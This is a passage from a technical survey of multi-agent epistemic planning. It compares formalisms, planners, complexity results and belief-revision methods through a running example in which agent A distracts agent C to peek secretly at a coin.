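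RP-MEP, a planner by Muise and colleagues, turns beliefs into fluents more directly. "C believes that the box is open" becomes one fluent, and "B believes that C believes that the box is open" becomes another, up to a nesting depth that the modeller sets. A classical planner then treats these as ordinary facts. *E-PDDL* (Fabiano, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) describes how RP-MEP's input language handles observers. Each action has a condition that an agent must meet to be aware of it. For opening the box, the condition is that the agent is looking. The planner checks this condition for each agent and adds the corresponding beliefs. If A has distracted C, C gets no new belief and still believes that the box is closed.

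The peek is harder to write. B should come to believe that A believes heads or that A believes tails, without knowing which. Engesser and colleagues explain that languages of this kind don't allow "or" inside a belief. Fabiano and colleagues wrote a program that translates the coin room for RP-MEP. It gives the peek the effect that the bystander believes that A believes "tails or not tails", which everyone believes anyway, even if A has never looked. The effect also depends on whether the peeker is looking, when it should depend on the bystander. Fabiano and colleagues say that the effect is not fully compatible with RP-MEP's language and that they are still working on partial observers.

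A modeller can get around the problem by adding a fluent, such as knows_side(A), that the peek makes true. B then believes knows_side(A) if he was looking, and a distracted C still believes it is false. The plan achieves its goals, including the stronger one about C. But knows_side(A) is only a label, so the modeller has to make sure that it agrees with what A believes about the coin.

Since beliefs are fluents here, a modeller can also make an effect depend on them. For example, if B believes that C is looking when A opens the box, B comes to believe that C believes it is open. This works even when B is wrong about whether C is looking. Fabiano and colleagues' translation does not produce such effects. It determines who really observes the action and makes each full observer believe that the other full observers know the result. If C is really looking away, B's belief about what C believes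 does not change, even if B thinks C was watching.

Fabiano and colleagues point out a drawback of explicit effects: the modeller must state how each action changes beliefs, and can easily forget or misstate a change to a nested belief. The modeller could also write an odd action in which opening the box makes an agent believe that the coin is tails up.

### Letting actions cause observations

DER, the action language of Rajaratnam and Thielscher (2021), in *Representing and Reasoning with Event Models for Epistemic Planning*, has neither visibility facts nor a list of observers for each action. Apart from preconditions, it describes actions with a single kind of rule, "a causes x if y". Here x is either a change to a fact or an observation that belongs to a particular agent. Rajaratnam and Thielscher use the coin room as their main example. For A and C the relevant rules are:

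- distract(A, C) causes ¬looking(C)
- peek(A) causes obs(A, tail) if tail
- peek(A) causes obs(A, peek(A)) if looking(A)
- peek(A) causes obs(C, peek(A)) if looking(C)

No rule about heads is needed, because A can conclude that the coin is heads up if she peeks and does not observe tails. The condition y can also mention knowledge, so in DER an observation can depend on what agents know.

A program turns these rules into an event model by splitting each action into one event for every combination of conditions that could hold. A's peek becomes eight events, because the coin can be heads or tails up and B and C can each be looking or not. An agent cannot tell two events apart if it gets the same observations in both. The model covers all actions of all agents and has 45 events, 24 of them peeks.

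If A distracts C and then peeks, C does not observe the peek and cannot distinguish it from any other action that C does not observe. C considers it possible that A has looked and possible that she has not, so A's original goal holds. If A peeks before distracting C, C learns that A knows and still knows this after being distracted.

In DER, agents' links form equivalence relations, so C can be unsure but never wrong. Rajaratnam and Thielscher prove that DER can describe any event model, in their sense of the term, and call it strictly more expressive than mA\*. That conclusion needs qualifying, because equivalence relations rule out the one-way link that an oblivious agent has in mA\*. A translation into DER would turn C's false belief into uncertainty.

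Buckingham and colleagues give a different reason why DER cannot represent Sally at the keyhole. They write that its event models ignore uncertainty about who is observing, and that the model for Anne's move has just two events. DER's definition does give two events if moving the marble is the only action, but the events differ in whether Sally is watching when Anne moves it. The model can therefore represent Anne being unsure whether Sally is watching, but not Anne being wrong about it, because DER excludes all false beliefs.

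The published rules for the coin room also specify no observations for opening the box or distracting someone, not even for the agent who does it. After distracting C, A cannot tell whether she did that or opened the box. A rule such as "distract(A, C) causes obs(A, distract(C))" would solve this. The model also has no event in which nothing happens, so an agent who observes nothing still knows that somebody has done something. A modeller can add a "wait" action that has no effects and causes no observations.

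### When A has no way to distract C

Kominis and Geffner's 2015 approach to planning with several agents makes every action public. If A peeks, C notices, even when C is looking elsewhere. A modeller can still include looking(C) and an action that makes it false, but what C notices will not depend on it. In the coin room, C therefore always learns that A knows which side is up, and no plan achieves A's goal. A could be helped only by a doubt C already had, such as whether A's eyesight is good enough to make out the coin. Engesser and colleagues count this approach among several that typically exclude actions that make an agent less certain, and note that this also excludes most false-belief tasks.

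*Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases* (Lorini and Romero, 2019) presents a system in which agents can miss actions, but no action can cause an agent to miss another. Each agent has a belief base, a set of formulas that it explicitly believes. An action consists of an agent, a fact that the agent makes true or false, and a list of who sees whom, which can include entries such as "C sees what A does" and "B sees that C sees what A does". This list is part of the action, not the state.

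Their example has a robot, a human, two boxes and two balls. The robot moves the black ball while the human watches, then moves the grey ball unseen after the human walks away. The modeller represents the human's absence by attaching a shorter list to the robot's second move, not by making walking away an action. A planner that had both versions of this move could therefore choose the unseen one while the human was still at the table. For the same reason, a planner in the coin room would never need to distract C. Agents also cannot have beliefs about who sees whom, because the entries on the list are not formulas that a belief base can contain.

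A also cannot peek at the coin in a way that shows B only that she has looked, because actions only set facts and everyone who sees an action learns the new value. Seeing an action adds a belief without removing the one it contradicts. If C believes that the box is closed and sees A open it, C's belief base then contains both "open" and "not open". Lorini and Romero acknowledge that this can happen and leave better ways of changing belief bases for later work.

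### Description languages

Fabiano and colleagues designed E-PDDL to be a common input language for epistemic planners. It adds fields for full and partial observers to PDDL. These fields hold the same information as the observability statements of mA\*, but a single description with variables covers all agents. Distracting C works as it does in mA\*. Fabiano and colleagues' program translates E-PDDL into input for RP-MEP and for EFP, a planner that works on epistemic states directly.

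The similarly named EPDDL, which Burigana and Fabiano wrote for the 2026 planning competition, is more general. Besides full, partial and oblivious observers, modellers can define other observability types by specifying how agents of each type link events. One such type could describe an agent who suspects that something happened, like Bill in the Wall Street bar. For each agent, every type has a condition, and exactly one of these conditions must be true in any given world. The conditions can mention beliefs, so a modeller can write that C notices the peek if C suspects A, which mA\* does not allow.

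"Distract C, then peek" works in EPDDL much as it does in mA\*. C has the partial type for the peek if looking(C) is true and the oblivious type if it is false. But Burigana and Fabiano's formal definition determines each agent's type once for the whole state and then uses it in every world. As in the original mA\*, B therefore ends up believing that C thinks the box is closed. EPDDL covers all standard event models, so a modeller can avoid this fault by writing separate events for each pattern of who is looking, as in the nine-event model for the peek, but the number of events again grows exponentially.

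The definition also has a gap when A cannot tell whether C is looking, as in the dark glasses example. EPDDL can mark several worlds as possibly actual, and a condition holds only if it is true in all of them. C is looking in some of the marked worlds and not in others, so neither condition holds and C has no type. Burigana and Fabiano write that their requirements guarantee each agent exactly one type, which is true if a single world is marked, but not in this case.

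### The formalisms compared

A's original goal requires only that C be left unsure, but the stronger goal requires a formalism with false beliefs.

| Formalism | Can an action change who observes? | Can an agent be wrong about who observes? | What is missing | "Distract C, then peek" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility facts | yes | no, only unsure | false beliefs; knowing "p or q" without knowing which | works, but needs a precondition against forgetting |
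| Seeing computed from the current state | yes | no | memory of what an agent saw earlier | works, but so does the wrong order |
| REDA | yes | yes | beliefs nested more than two deep | works, and C is wrong about A |
| RP-MEP | yes | yes, if the modeller writes the effects accordingly | "or" inside beliefs; nesting beyond a set depth | works with an extra fluent, and C is wrong about A |
| DER | yes | no, only unsure | false beliefs | works, and C is unsure about A |
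| Public actions only | no | no | agents who miss an action | impossible |
| Belief bases with a list of who sees whom | no | no, agents have no beliefs about it | looking without changing anything; dropping old beliefs | impossible |
| EPDDL | yes | yes, but simple descriptions give wrong beliefs about others' beliefs | a type for agents when the planner cannot tell whether they are looking | works, and C is wrong about A |

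## Searching for a plan that changes who observes

RP-MEP and several other formalisms use a classical planner for the search, but a planner that works with full epistemic states has to search through them itself. In *EFP and PG-EFP*, Le, Fabiano and colleagues (2018) describe the basic method, which is forward search. Their first example is the coin in the box, in a version where B is looking away at the start, so the plan also needs the signal. They knew of no earlier system that could handle this problem.

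Their planner EFP works as follows:

1. Put the initial state in a queue, together with an empty plan.
2. Take the first entry from the queue. If the goal is true in its state, return its plan.
3. Otherwise, compute the next state for every action that is executable there, and add each one to the end of the queue with its longer plan.
4. Go back to step 2, or report failure if the queue is empty.

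If several initial states are possible, an entry holds one state for each of them, and an action must be executable in all of them. The search is breadth-first, so it returns a shortest possible plan. EFP finds the distraction by trying executable actions in breadth-first order, without any step specific to distraction.

Trying everything quickly becomes expensive. A ground action is an action with its agents filled in, such as "B distracts C". With three agents, the rules of the coin room give 21 of them: three each for opening, peeking and shouting, and six each for distracting and signalling. Many are not executable at a given moment, since nobody can peek into a closed box or signal to an agent who is already looking. If everyone is looking at the start and the plan has to work for both sides of the coin, the numbers are:

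| Plan length | Sequences of 21 actions | Executable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 7 |
| 2 | 441 | 40 |
| 3 | 9,261 | 244 |
| 4 | 194,481 | 1,564 |
| 5 | 4,084,101 | 10,588 |
| 6 | 85,766,121 | 73,828 |
| 7 | 1,801,088,541 | 527,020 |

Only four of the 244 executable sequences of length three achieve A's original goal. In all four, A opens the box and either A or B distracts C, in either order, and then A peeks.

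### Recognising a state that has come up before

Many action sequences return the agents to a situation they were already in. Suppose A distracts C and then signals to C. Everyone is looking again and nobody has learned anything about the coin, but the product update has turned the two original worlds into six. Four of these are reachable from the actual world: two that A and C now consider possible, and the two original worlds, which B still considers possible because he missed both actions.

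A planner needs the notion of bisimulation to recognize that this is the initial state again. Worlds matched by a bisimulation agree on every fluent, and if an agent has a link from one of them to a world w, it also has a link from the other to a world that matches w. Two states are bisimilar if such a matching pairs their actual worlds and the link condition holds in both directions. In the example, the two heads worlds match each other, and so do the two tails worlds. Merging each pair leaves the two worlds of the initial state.

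Merging all bisimilar worlds in this way is called bisimulation contraction. It yields the smallest model in which the same formulas are true, as *Better Bounded Bisimulation Contractions* (2024) explains. Bisimilar states also remain bisimilar after any action, so a plan that works from one works from the other, and the planner can keep just one of them.

EFP did not check for repeated states, because comparing two graphs takes a lot of computation and Le and colleagues did not know whether the check would be worthwhile. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2024) describes a later remedy by Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann. Their method computes contractions in a fixed order, so bisimilar states become identical and the planner only has to test for equality.

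However, epistemic states repeat less often than classical ones. The seven actions available at the start of the coin room lead to only four different sets of facts, in which either the box is open or one of the three agents is looking away. But they lead to seven different epistemic states because, for example, when A or B distracts C, the other still thinks C is looking. The order of actions can matter too. The facts end up the same whether A opens the box before or after distracting C, so a classical planner would keep only one of the two sequences. An epistemic planner has to keep both, because C knows the box is open if A opened it first, but otherwise believes it is closed.

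### How hidden actions enlarge a state

The model grew from two worlds to twelve over the three-step coin plan, because it has to keep the old worlds for the agents who miss an action. Five of the twelve worlds are unreachable.

*EFP 2.0* (Fabiano, Burigana and colleagues, 2020) avoids much of this copying by representing each state as a possibility, which consists of the facts in one world and, for each agent, the set of possibilities that the agent considers. When an action occurs, the planner computes new possibilities for the agents who observe it. An oblivious agent keeps its old set, and the planner stores a pointer to it.

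For the coin plan, the distraction adds two possibilities to the original two, and opening the box adds four more. The peek adds only three, one for the actual world and two for what B believes. C's beliefs still point to the two possibilities from just after the distraction, which point to the original two. The final state therefore has only these seven possibilities, and the planner never builds the five unreachable ones.

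This removes the waste, but states can still go on growing as plans get longer. Although there are only finitely many combinations of facts, the same combination can appear in a state many times with different beliefs attached, as Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025) point out in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*.

Planning also takes more computation when the agents know little at the start. In one of Le and colleagues' test problems, two agents look for boxes in a corridor, and the initial state has 512 worlds. Neither agent can tell any of these worlds apart, which gives 2 × 512² = 524,288 links before anyone has acted.

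### Why the distraction looks useless

Planners usually handle large searches with a heuristic, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal, and expand the most promising states first. A simple heuristic counts the parts of the goal that are still unmet. Le and colleagues report that two earlier epistemic planning systems used something similar. A's goal has three parts, and the one about C is already true at the start.

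| Actions so far | Unmet parts | Actions still needed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 3 |
| A distracts C | 2 | 2 |
| A distracts C, opens the box | 2 | 1 |
| A distracts C, opens the box, peeks | 0 | 0 |
| A opens the box | 2 | 2 |
| A opens the box, peeks while C watches | 1 | no plan exists |

The distraction brings A one step closer to her goal but does not change the count. The count falls to 1 when A peeks in front of C, even though C will never unlearn what it has seen. Every state after that mistake also has a count of 1, while the states on the way to a solution have a count of 2. A planner that always expands the state with the lowest count will therefore keep expanding states that follow the mistake for as long as it finds new ones.

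Adding the number of actions taken so far to the count reduces the problem. The mistaken peek then scores 1 + 2 = 3 and the states after it score at least 4, so the search soon returns to the distraction, which scores 2 + 1 = 3.

PG-EFP, the second planner by Le and colleagues, uses a more elaborate heuristic. It builds an epistemic planning graph, which starts from the current state and adds, level by level, the partial effects of every action that might be applicable. Effects never cancel each other. For each subgoal, the planner finds the first level at which it might be true, and the heuristic is the sum of these levels.

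But C's ignorance already holds in the current state, so its level is 0 both before and after the distraction. The other two parts do not depend on whether C is looking, so the distraction again does not improve the score. This fits the test results, in which PG-EFP failed on some problems whose goals required an agent not to know something.

Taken literally, the definition also fails for B's part of the goal. It counts an "or" inside a belief as true only if one alternative holds in all the worlds B considers possible. After A peeks in front of B, she knows the coin is heads in one of his worlds, and she knows it is tails in the other. Neither alternative holds in both, so the graph does not show that B now believes A knows the result.

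The planning graph also works only if the set of agents who observe an action does not depend on the state. Le and colleagues therefore first translate each problem into one with a separate action for each pattern of observers. In the Grapevine domain, where agents move between rooms and share secrets with whoever is there, the translation was too large for them to run PG-EFP.

### When a search may never end

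If no plan exists, forward search may go on forever. Bolander and Andersen showed in 2011 that the existence of a plan is decidable for a single agent but only semi-decidable for several. Breadth-first search eventually finds a plan if there is one, but no algorithm can determine in every case that there is none.

Some undecidability proofs encode a computing machine in an epistemic state and use postconditions to step through the machine's states. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* uses no postconditions, and its preconditions contain no beliefs about beliefs. It starts from Post's Correspondence Problem, which involves a set of blocks, each with one string of 0s and 1s at the top and another at the bottom. The problem is to decide whether some sequence of blocks, with repeats allowed, spells the same string along the top and the bottom. For example, the blocks 0/01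 and 10/0, laid in that order, spell 010 both times. No algorithm can solve the problem for every set of blocks.

The proof turns a set of blocks into a planning problem:

1. The initial state has a root world from which two branches start, one for the top string and one for the bottom string.
2. For each block there is an action that lengthens both branches by the symbols on that block.
3. One action ends this building stage by deleting a marker world.
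4. The remaining actions delete the last symbol of both branches, which succeeds only if the two symbols are the same.
5. The goal is that both branches have shrunk back to the root.

A plan exists if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so an algorithm that could decide whether a plan exists could also decide whether the puzzle has a solution. The result holds for two or more agents under any of the usual logics of knowledge or belief.

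Distraction does not by itself make planning undecidable. The same paper lists planning as known to be decidable when all preconditions and postconditions mention only facts. The coin room meets this condition if we leave out shouting, which requires the agent to believe what it shouts. Who is looking is a fact, so the standard event models for opening and peeking need no beliefs in their preconditions.

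A goal like A's contains beliefs nested two deep, so we can check it by following at most two links from the actual world. If preconditions mention only facts, what lies within two links after an action depends only on what lay within two links before it. The planner can therefore ignore everything deeper, and the part that remains can take only finitely many forms. If preconditions mention beliefs, each action may depend on one more link than the last, so no fixed depth is enough for plans of every length.

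Even a finite number of states can be far too many to search. The coin room has eight fluents, which allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations of facts. A state one link deep consists of one such combination and a set of combinations for each of the three agents, so there are up to 256 × (2²⁵⁶)³ = 2⁷⁷⁶ such states. The planning algorithm in *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* uses the same idea and keeps each state accurate only up to a chosen depth of nesting.

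Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the problem description, and that no problem solvable within such limits is essentially harder. Some fragments of epistemic planning are in the same class, but Engesser and colleagues note in their paper on REDA that these fragments typically forbid actions that make an agent less certain.

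The ban rules out distracting C, and it also rules out any peek by A that C misses. At the start, C knows that A has not seen the coin. After A peeks, this is no longer true, so C can no longer know it, even if C was already facing the wall and nobody had to distract it. A fragment with this restriction therefore excludes every plan in which A looks at the coin without C finding out.

REDA itself, which allows at most two nested beliefs, is an exception. It can represent a peek that C does not see, and planning is still no harder than classical planning.

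### What planners have solved

Two groups have published times for the coin room at several plan lengths. The planners by Le and colleagues had 31 ground actions to choose from. Burigana, Fabiano and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning in ASP*, used the version with 21 actions to compare EFP 2.0 with their own planner, PLATO. They wrote PLATO in answer set programming, a style of programming in which one states rules and a general solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy them. PLATO looks for plans of length one, then two, and so on, and reuses what the solver has learned at shorter lengths. The times are in seconds:

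| Shortest plan | EFP | PG-EFP | EFP 2.0, possibilities | EFP 2.0, Kripke models | PLATO | PLATO, checking for repeated states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 1.16 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 3.58 | 1.44 | 0.37 | 1.44 | 1.21 | 4.21 |
| 6 | | | 2.93 | 14.62 | 6.69 | 31.82 |
| 7 | | | 6.00 | 38.26 | 16.18 | 278.80 |

The first two planners ran on a different computer from the others, so small differences between the two groups mean little. For plans of length seven, planning with possibilities is about six times as fast as planning with Kripke models. Checking for repeated states makes PLATO 17 times slower at that length, because writing out the rules for bisimulation takes longer than the search that the check avoids.

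PG-EFP is slower than EFP on the two shorter problems and faster on the third, where its plan has six steps instead of five. Le and colleagues also included a coin problem with no solution. PG-EFP rejected it in 0.43 seconds because its planning graph always stops growing, while EFP was still searching at the 25-minute limit.

Besides distracting agents, a planner can change who observes an announcement by moving the speaker. In the Selective Communication domain, agents walk between rooms along a corridor, and everyone in the same room or a neighbouring one hears an announcement. A typical goal is that some agents learn a fact and others do not, so the planner must first send the speaker to the right room. Le and colleagues tested a version with seven agents and eight rooms. For a nine-step plan, RP-MEP took 0.3 seconds with simple beliefs but 312 seconds with beliefs nested four deep. EFP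 took about 24 seconds in both cases, because its states do not grow with the formulas. PG-EFP took less than 2 seconds on this problem but timed out on the problems with five-step and seven-step plans, which EFP solved in 0.2 and 1.9 seconds.

Le and Fabiano's group later developed EFP's heuristics further in *H-EFP* (Fabiano, Platt and colleagues, 2024). Briglia and colleagues then tried to learn a heuristic from examples. Their planner, called deep, explores small problems at random, finds goal states and works backwards to label each earlier state with its distance to the nearest goal. A graph neural network learns to predict that distance. It repeatedly updates its description of each world using the worlds linked to it.

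In principle, this solves the problem that distracting C looks useless. The true distance falls from three to two when A distracts C, and a well-trained network's estimate will fall too. But Briglia and colleagues remove from the training data every state from which no goal can be reached. These include the states that follow the most tempting mistake, peeking while C watches, so the network is never trained on them.

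In their tests, the planner solved 75 of 79 problems when it added the number of steps to the estimate, and 49 when it used the estimate alone. Using one of their encodings, it solved a six-step coin problem in under four seconds with the steps added, but could not solve it within ten minutes without them. On a Selective Communication problem with a six-step solution, the estimate alone led to a plan of 1,951 steps.

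The gains over breadth-first search are more modest. On three coin problems that were not in the training data, deep expanded 75 states on average, compared with 102 for breadth-first search, but took 279 milliseconds instead of 118 because consulting the network is slow. Coin plans of five, six and seven steps required expanding 77, 381 and 1,817 states, a nearly fivefold increase with each additional step. In Grapevine, breadth-first search solved ten of twelve problems and the learned heuristic solved eight. Briglia and colleagues explain that solutions are rare in Grapevine and that similar states can need quite different plans.

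One network, trained only on Grapevine and the corridor with boxes, solved 64 of 75 problems across all domains, while the best of the four H-EFP heuristics solved 62. Briglia and colleagues recommend running several heuristics in parallel.

### Plans that have to work when A is in doubt

All these planners assume that actions succeed and that whoever carries out a step will be willing to do so. Engesser, Bolander and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination*, examine the second assumption with a story about a key. Anne is away and wants Bob to be able to use her apartment, so she puts the key under the doormat. Bob does not know this. He can try to take the key from under the mat, an action with two possible events:

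- If the key is there, Bob ends up holding it.
- If it is not there, nothing changes.

The key is in fact there, so the attempt is a complete plan from an outside observer's point of view. A strong plan is guaranteed to reach the goal, and the attempt is not strong for Bob because he considers both events possible and will learn whether he has the key only after trying. Anne knows that the attempt would succeed, but she also knows that Bob has no reason to expect it to, so she cannot count on him to try and should call him first.

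In an implicitly coordinated plan, each agent knows when its turn comes that its action is applicable and that the rest of the plan will then work. If agent i₁ performs action a₁, agent i₂ performs a₂, and so on up to aₙ, the initial state has to satisfy

K(i₁, ⟨a₁⟩ K(i₂, ⟨a₂⟩ … K(iₙ, ⟨aₙ⟩ φ) … )),

where K(i, ψ) means that i knows ψ, ⟨a⟩ψ means that a is applicable and certain to make ψ true, and φ is the goal.

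This test removes two of the four three-step coin plans, the ones in which B distracts C without A noticing. A expects C to notice if she peeks, so she won't peek. EFP accepts these plans because it checks only what would happen if everyone followed them. The two plans in which A distracts C herself pass the test. B can help if he can tell A, without C hearing, that C has looked away.

A distraction that may fail can be modeled in the same way as the story of the key. Suppose A does not know whether C is too absorbed in the box to be distracted. The attempt to distract C then has two possible events. C looks away if it is not too absorbed, and keeps looking if it is. Together with the two sides of the coin, this gives A four worlds to plan for. If she tries to distract C, opens the box and peeks, she achieves her goal in only two of them, because in the other two C watches her peek.

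If A can see whether C has looked away, her next step can depend on it. Engesser, Bolander and colleagues represent such plans as policies, which assign actions to what an agent knows at each point. To find a policy, a planner chooses one action at each step but must find a continuation for every possible outcome. If C looks away, A opens the box and peeks. If C does not, A needs another method that is sure to work, such as having B lead C out of the room. Without one, there is no strong policy, meaning a finite policy that reaches the goal whatever happens. Repeating the distraction until it works is not a strong policy if every attempt might fail, since no finite number of attempts is guaranteed to succeed.

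If C is wearing dark glasses, A cannot tell whether the distraction has worked. A policy has to prescribe the same action in situations that the agent cannot distinguish, so A must peek in all four worlds or in none. Peeking fails in two of them, but if she never peeks, she stays ignorant in all four. The plan needs a step between the distraction and the peek in which A learns where C is looking. She could hold up a coin of her own and see whether C reacts, or B could nod to her if he has a better view of C's eyes.

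Even then, A may have no other way to stop C from watching. Her best policy is to peek if C has looked away and otherwise leave the box alone. C then never finds out, but A learns which side is up in only two of the four worlds. A planner that looks for strong plans rejects this cautious policy along with the reckless one. To get the cautious policy, the modeller has to change the goal, for example by requiring A to know which side is up only if the distraction worked.

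## What a distracted agent believes, and what happens when it looks again

All the successful coin plans so far depend on what C believes while looking away. In mA*, an agent who misses an action believes that nothing happened. Baral and colleagues base this on a principle of inertia, that agents believe only what they are forced to believe and keep their beliefs until something changes them. (This is questioned in a margin note in the 2019 version.) The assumption is reasonable for someone who glances away from a closed box.

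C, however, is a full observer of the distraction and knows that only A has a key. A person in C's position might wonder why A wanted them to look elsewhere. In mA*, C infers nothing about A's motive, and the state contains little to infer it from. The state records that C is not looking, but not that A caused this. The only sign of A's role is that A, unlike B, knows that C has looked away.

### Suspicion and motive

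Some formalisms can represent C's suspicion. In the extension of mA* by Pham, Son and Pontelli, a modeller could have the distraction make the fluent suspicious(C) true, and specify that a suspicious C may have observed the opening and may be aware of the peek. A's plan then still achieves her original goal, but not the stronger goal that C believes A does not know.

The modeller has written this suspicion in directly, so C would be just as suspicious if A had pointed at a bird outside the window. To infer something from A's motive, C would have to reason that A gains from the distraction only if she wants to do something unseen. That requires C to have beliefs about A's goals, but in the formalisms discussed so far, agents have beliefs only about facts and other beliefs. The implicitly coordinated plans of Engesser, Bolander and colleagues come closest, because there an agent considers whether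 another has reason to act. However, all the agents share one goal, so none has a reason to hide anything from the others.

### C peeks into the open box

Now suppose that A has carried out her plan (distract C, open the box, peek) and then signals to C to look again. A and C observe the signal. B misses it, just as he missed the distraction. Everyone is now looking at the box, and after merging bisimilar worlds only four are left:

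| World | Coin | Box | A's links lead to | B's links lead to | C's links lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, the actual world | heads | open | x1 | x1, x2 | x3, x4 |
| x2 | tails | open | x2 | x1, x2 | x3, x4 |
| x3 | heads | closed | x3, x4 | x3, x4 | x3, x4 |
| x4 | tails | closed | x3, x4 | x3, x4 | x3, x4 |

Oddly, C is looking at an open box but believes that it is closed, because the signal only makes looking(C) true and the domain has no action by which C simply sees the lid. In *Beyond the Spell*, a logical study of misdirection, Icard and Fervari (2024) distinguish merely seeing something from seeing it and forming a belief about it. They argue that showing people something always produces a belief, because it draws their attention to it. On that account, the signal should have been enough to correct C's belief.

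Next, C peeks into the box:

1. A peek requires that the box is open and that C is looking. Both are true in x1, so C can peek.
2. C is a full observer, so C's only link from h, the event in which the peeker finds heads, is a loop. A and B are partial observers.
3. The new actual world is (x1, h). C's old links from x1 lead to x3 and x4, so C's new links could only lead to (x3, h) and (x4, h).
4. Event h requires an open box, and the box is closed in x3 and x4. Neither pair exists, so C has no links.

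C now believes every formula, as B did when A signalled to him too late, so a planner whose goal was for C to learn the side would accept this result. Strangely, A's stronger goal, that C believes A does not know, is also true even though the weaker goal, that C does not believe A knows, is false.

Only (x1, h) and (x2, t) are still reachable, and C has no links from either. A and B therefore believe that C believes everything. If the planner works out the observers in every world, B instead thinks that C has learned the side in the normal way, but C's own beliefs are still inconsistent.

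### The property that C's beliefs lose

KD45 places three conditions on an agent's links:

- Seriality: the agent has at least one link from every world.
- Transitivity: if the agent has links from w to v and from v to u, it also has one from w to u.
- Euclideanness: if the agent has links from w to v and from w to u, it also has one from v to u.

Seriality keeps beliefs consistent, and the other two properties make agents aware of what they do and don't believe. C's peek breaks only seriality. The old state and the event model are both serial, but the product update keeps a link only if it leads to a pair that exists.

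Son, Pham and Pontelli (2024), in *On Dealing with False Beliefs and Maintaining KD45n Property*, give another reason to preserve KD45. In this logic, a planner can define knowledge as true belief and so needs only one operator for both. After the failed peek, C would by this definition know every true formula, including that A has secretly looked at the coin. Since the product update never adds links, no later action can restore C's beliefs.

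A can avoid the problem by opening the box before she distracts C. C then knows that the box is open, and if C looks inside later, C learns that the coin is heads up. C continues to believe that A does not know this, so the stronger goal still holds after C's second look. The opposite order was better when C suspected only A's peek.

C's beliefs would also remain consistent if C's suspicion extended to the opening of the box. Some of C's possible worlds would then contain an open box, and the peek would leave only those with heads. C would learn that the coin shows heads but remain unsure whether A knew it.

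### Why the repair in mA* does not help

Before a sensing action, the 2019 version of mA* checks whether any full observer is wrong about the sensed fact. If so, it replaces that agent's links from the actual world with a link from that world to itself. An agent who is convinced that a coin shows tails, but looks and sees heads, therefore ends up believing it shows heads.

C does not meet the condition because its links lead to one heads world and one tails world, so it has no false belief about the coin. C does have a false belief about the box, which is part of the precondition, but the repair does not check full observers for false beliefs about the precondition. The theorem that full observers come to believe the true value still holds, but only because C believes every statement, including the true one.

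A second peek works, but by accident. C now believes every formula, including that the coin is tails up, so the condition for the repair holds. mA* then gives C a loop at the actual world, and C believes that the coin is heads up.

In the version Son presented in 2024, the repair also covers partial observers who are wrong about the precondition. It still corrects full observers only on the sensed fact, so C's first peek fails as before. If B peeks while C watches, C gets a loop at x1. But the coin is heads up in x1, so C learns which side is up just by watching B, which a partial observer should not be able to do.

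The loop gives an agent true beliefs about everything, not just about the fact in question. Son and colleagues criticise the repair for this, with an example in which announcing one fact also teaches the listener an unrelated one. The same happens in the coin room if A tells C that the box is open. C then considers only x1 possible, so C knows that the coin is heads up without having looked.

Pham and colleagues' edge-conditioned semantics doesn't solve C's problem either. Its conditions select the right event links for each observer, but C's links would still have to lead to an open box in a world where the box is closed.

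### An update that can add links

Son and colleagues therefore change the product update itself. They keep the ordinary links and add two rules:

- Suppose an agent has a loop at an event, and none of the worlds it considered possible fits any event it now considers possible. The agent then gets a loop at the new world.
- Suppose two new worlds both receive such loops, and a chain of the agent's old links, followed in either direction, connected the worlds they came from. The agent then also gets links between the new worlds, if it links their events and had no direct link between the old worlds.

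The first rule applies whether the agent was wrong about the coin or about the box. C gets a loop at (x1, h) and believes that the box is open and the coin is heads up. The second rule is meant to keep agents from gaining knowledge they have no basis for. Without it, the plan in which A opens the box before signaling to B would also fail. When A peeks, B learns that A knows which side is up but does not learn which side it is.

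The result for C depends on which worlds the planner has kept. In the four-world state, C's only link after the peek is the loop at the actual world. A knows the side in that world, so C believes that A knows it. This reveals A's secret to C, although nothing C saw shows that A had looked before.

In one of the five unreachable worlds left over from the three-step plan, the coin is heads up, C is looking away and the box is open, but A has not peeked. C's links from this world and from the actual world lead to the same closed-box worlds, so a chain of links connects the two. If the planner has kept this unreachable world, the second rule also gives C a link to that world's successor. C then learns that the coin is heads up but remains unsure whether A knows, which is the sensible outcome.

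With the new update, deleting unreachable worlds or merging bisimilar ones is therefore no longer safe. A planner that uses this update has to keep worlds it would otherwise delete, or its predictions will depend on when it last simplified its model.

Son and colleagues prove that their update preserves KD45 if the state and the event model both satisfy it, all preconditions mention only facts, and, for each event and agent, either the agent has a loop at the event or the preconditions of the events it considers possible there together cover every possible world. All the event models of mA* meet this last condition, because observers have loops and an oblivious agent's link leads to "nothing happens", which can occur in any world. *Exploring the KD45n Property of a Kripke Model*, by Son, Pontelli and colleagues, gave an earlier condition that did not cover world-altering actions with oblivious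 agents, and so excluded a distraction that B misses.

Soon after publication, Son pointed out a remaining flaw. Suppose C is rightly convinced that the coin is heads up but wrongly convinced that the box is closed. When C hears that the box is open, the second rule can add a link to a world where the coin is tails up, and C then stops believing the coin is heads up for no reason. Son concludes that the rule should apply more selectively.

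### Postulates for revising beliefs

Thielscher and Son start from the conditions that any method of correcting beliefs should satisfy. They adapt the AGM postulates, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed in 1985 for a single agent, to a state that contains the beliefs of several agents. When an agent receives new information about the facts:

- the agent believes it afterwards;
- nobody gains beliefs about the facts that do not follow from the old beliefs and the new information;
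- if the information does not contradict what the agent believed, nobody loses any beliefs about the facts;
- if the information is consistent, so are the agent's new beliefs, and nobody else's beliefs become inconsistent.

Further postulates concern repeated revision. One requires that if a second piece of information contradicts the first, the resulting beliefs are the same as if only the second had arrived.

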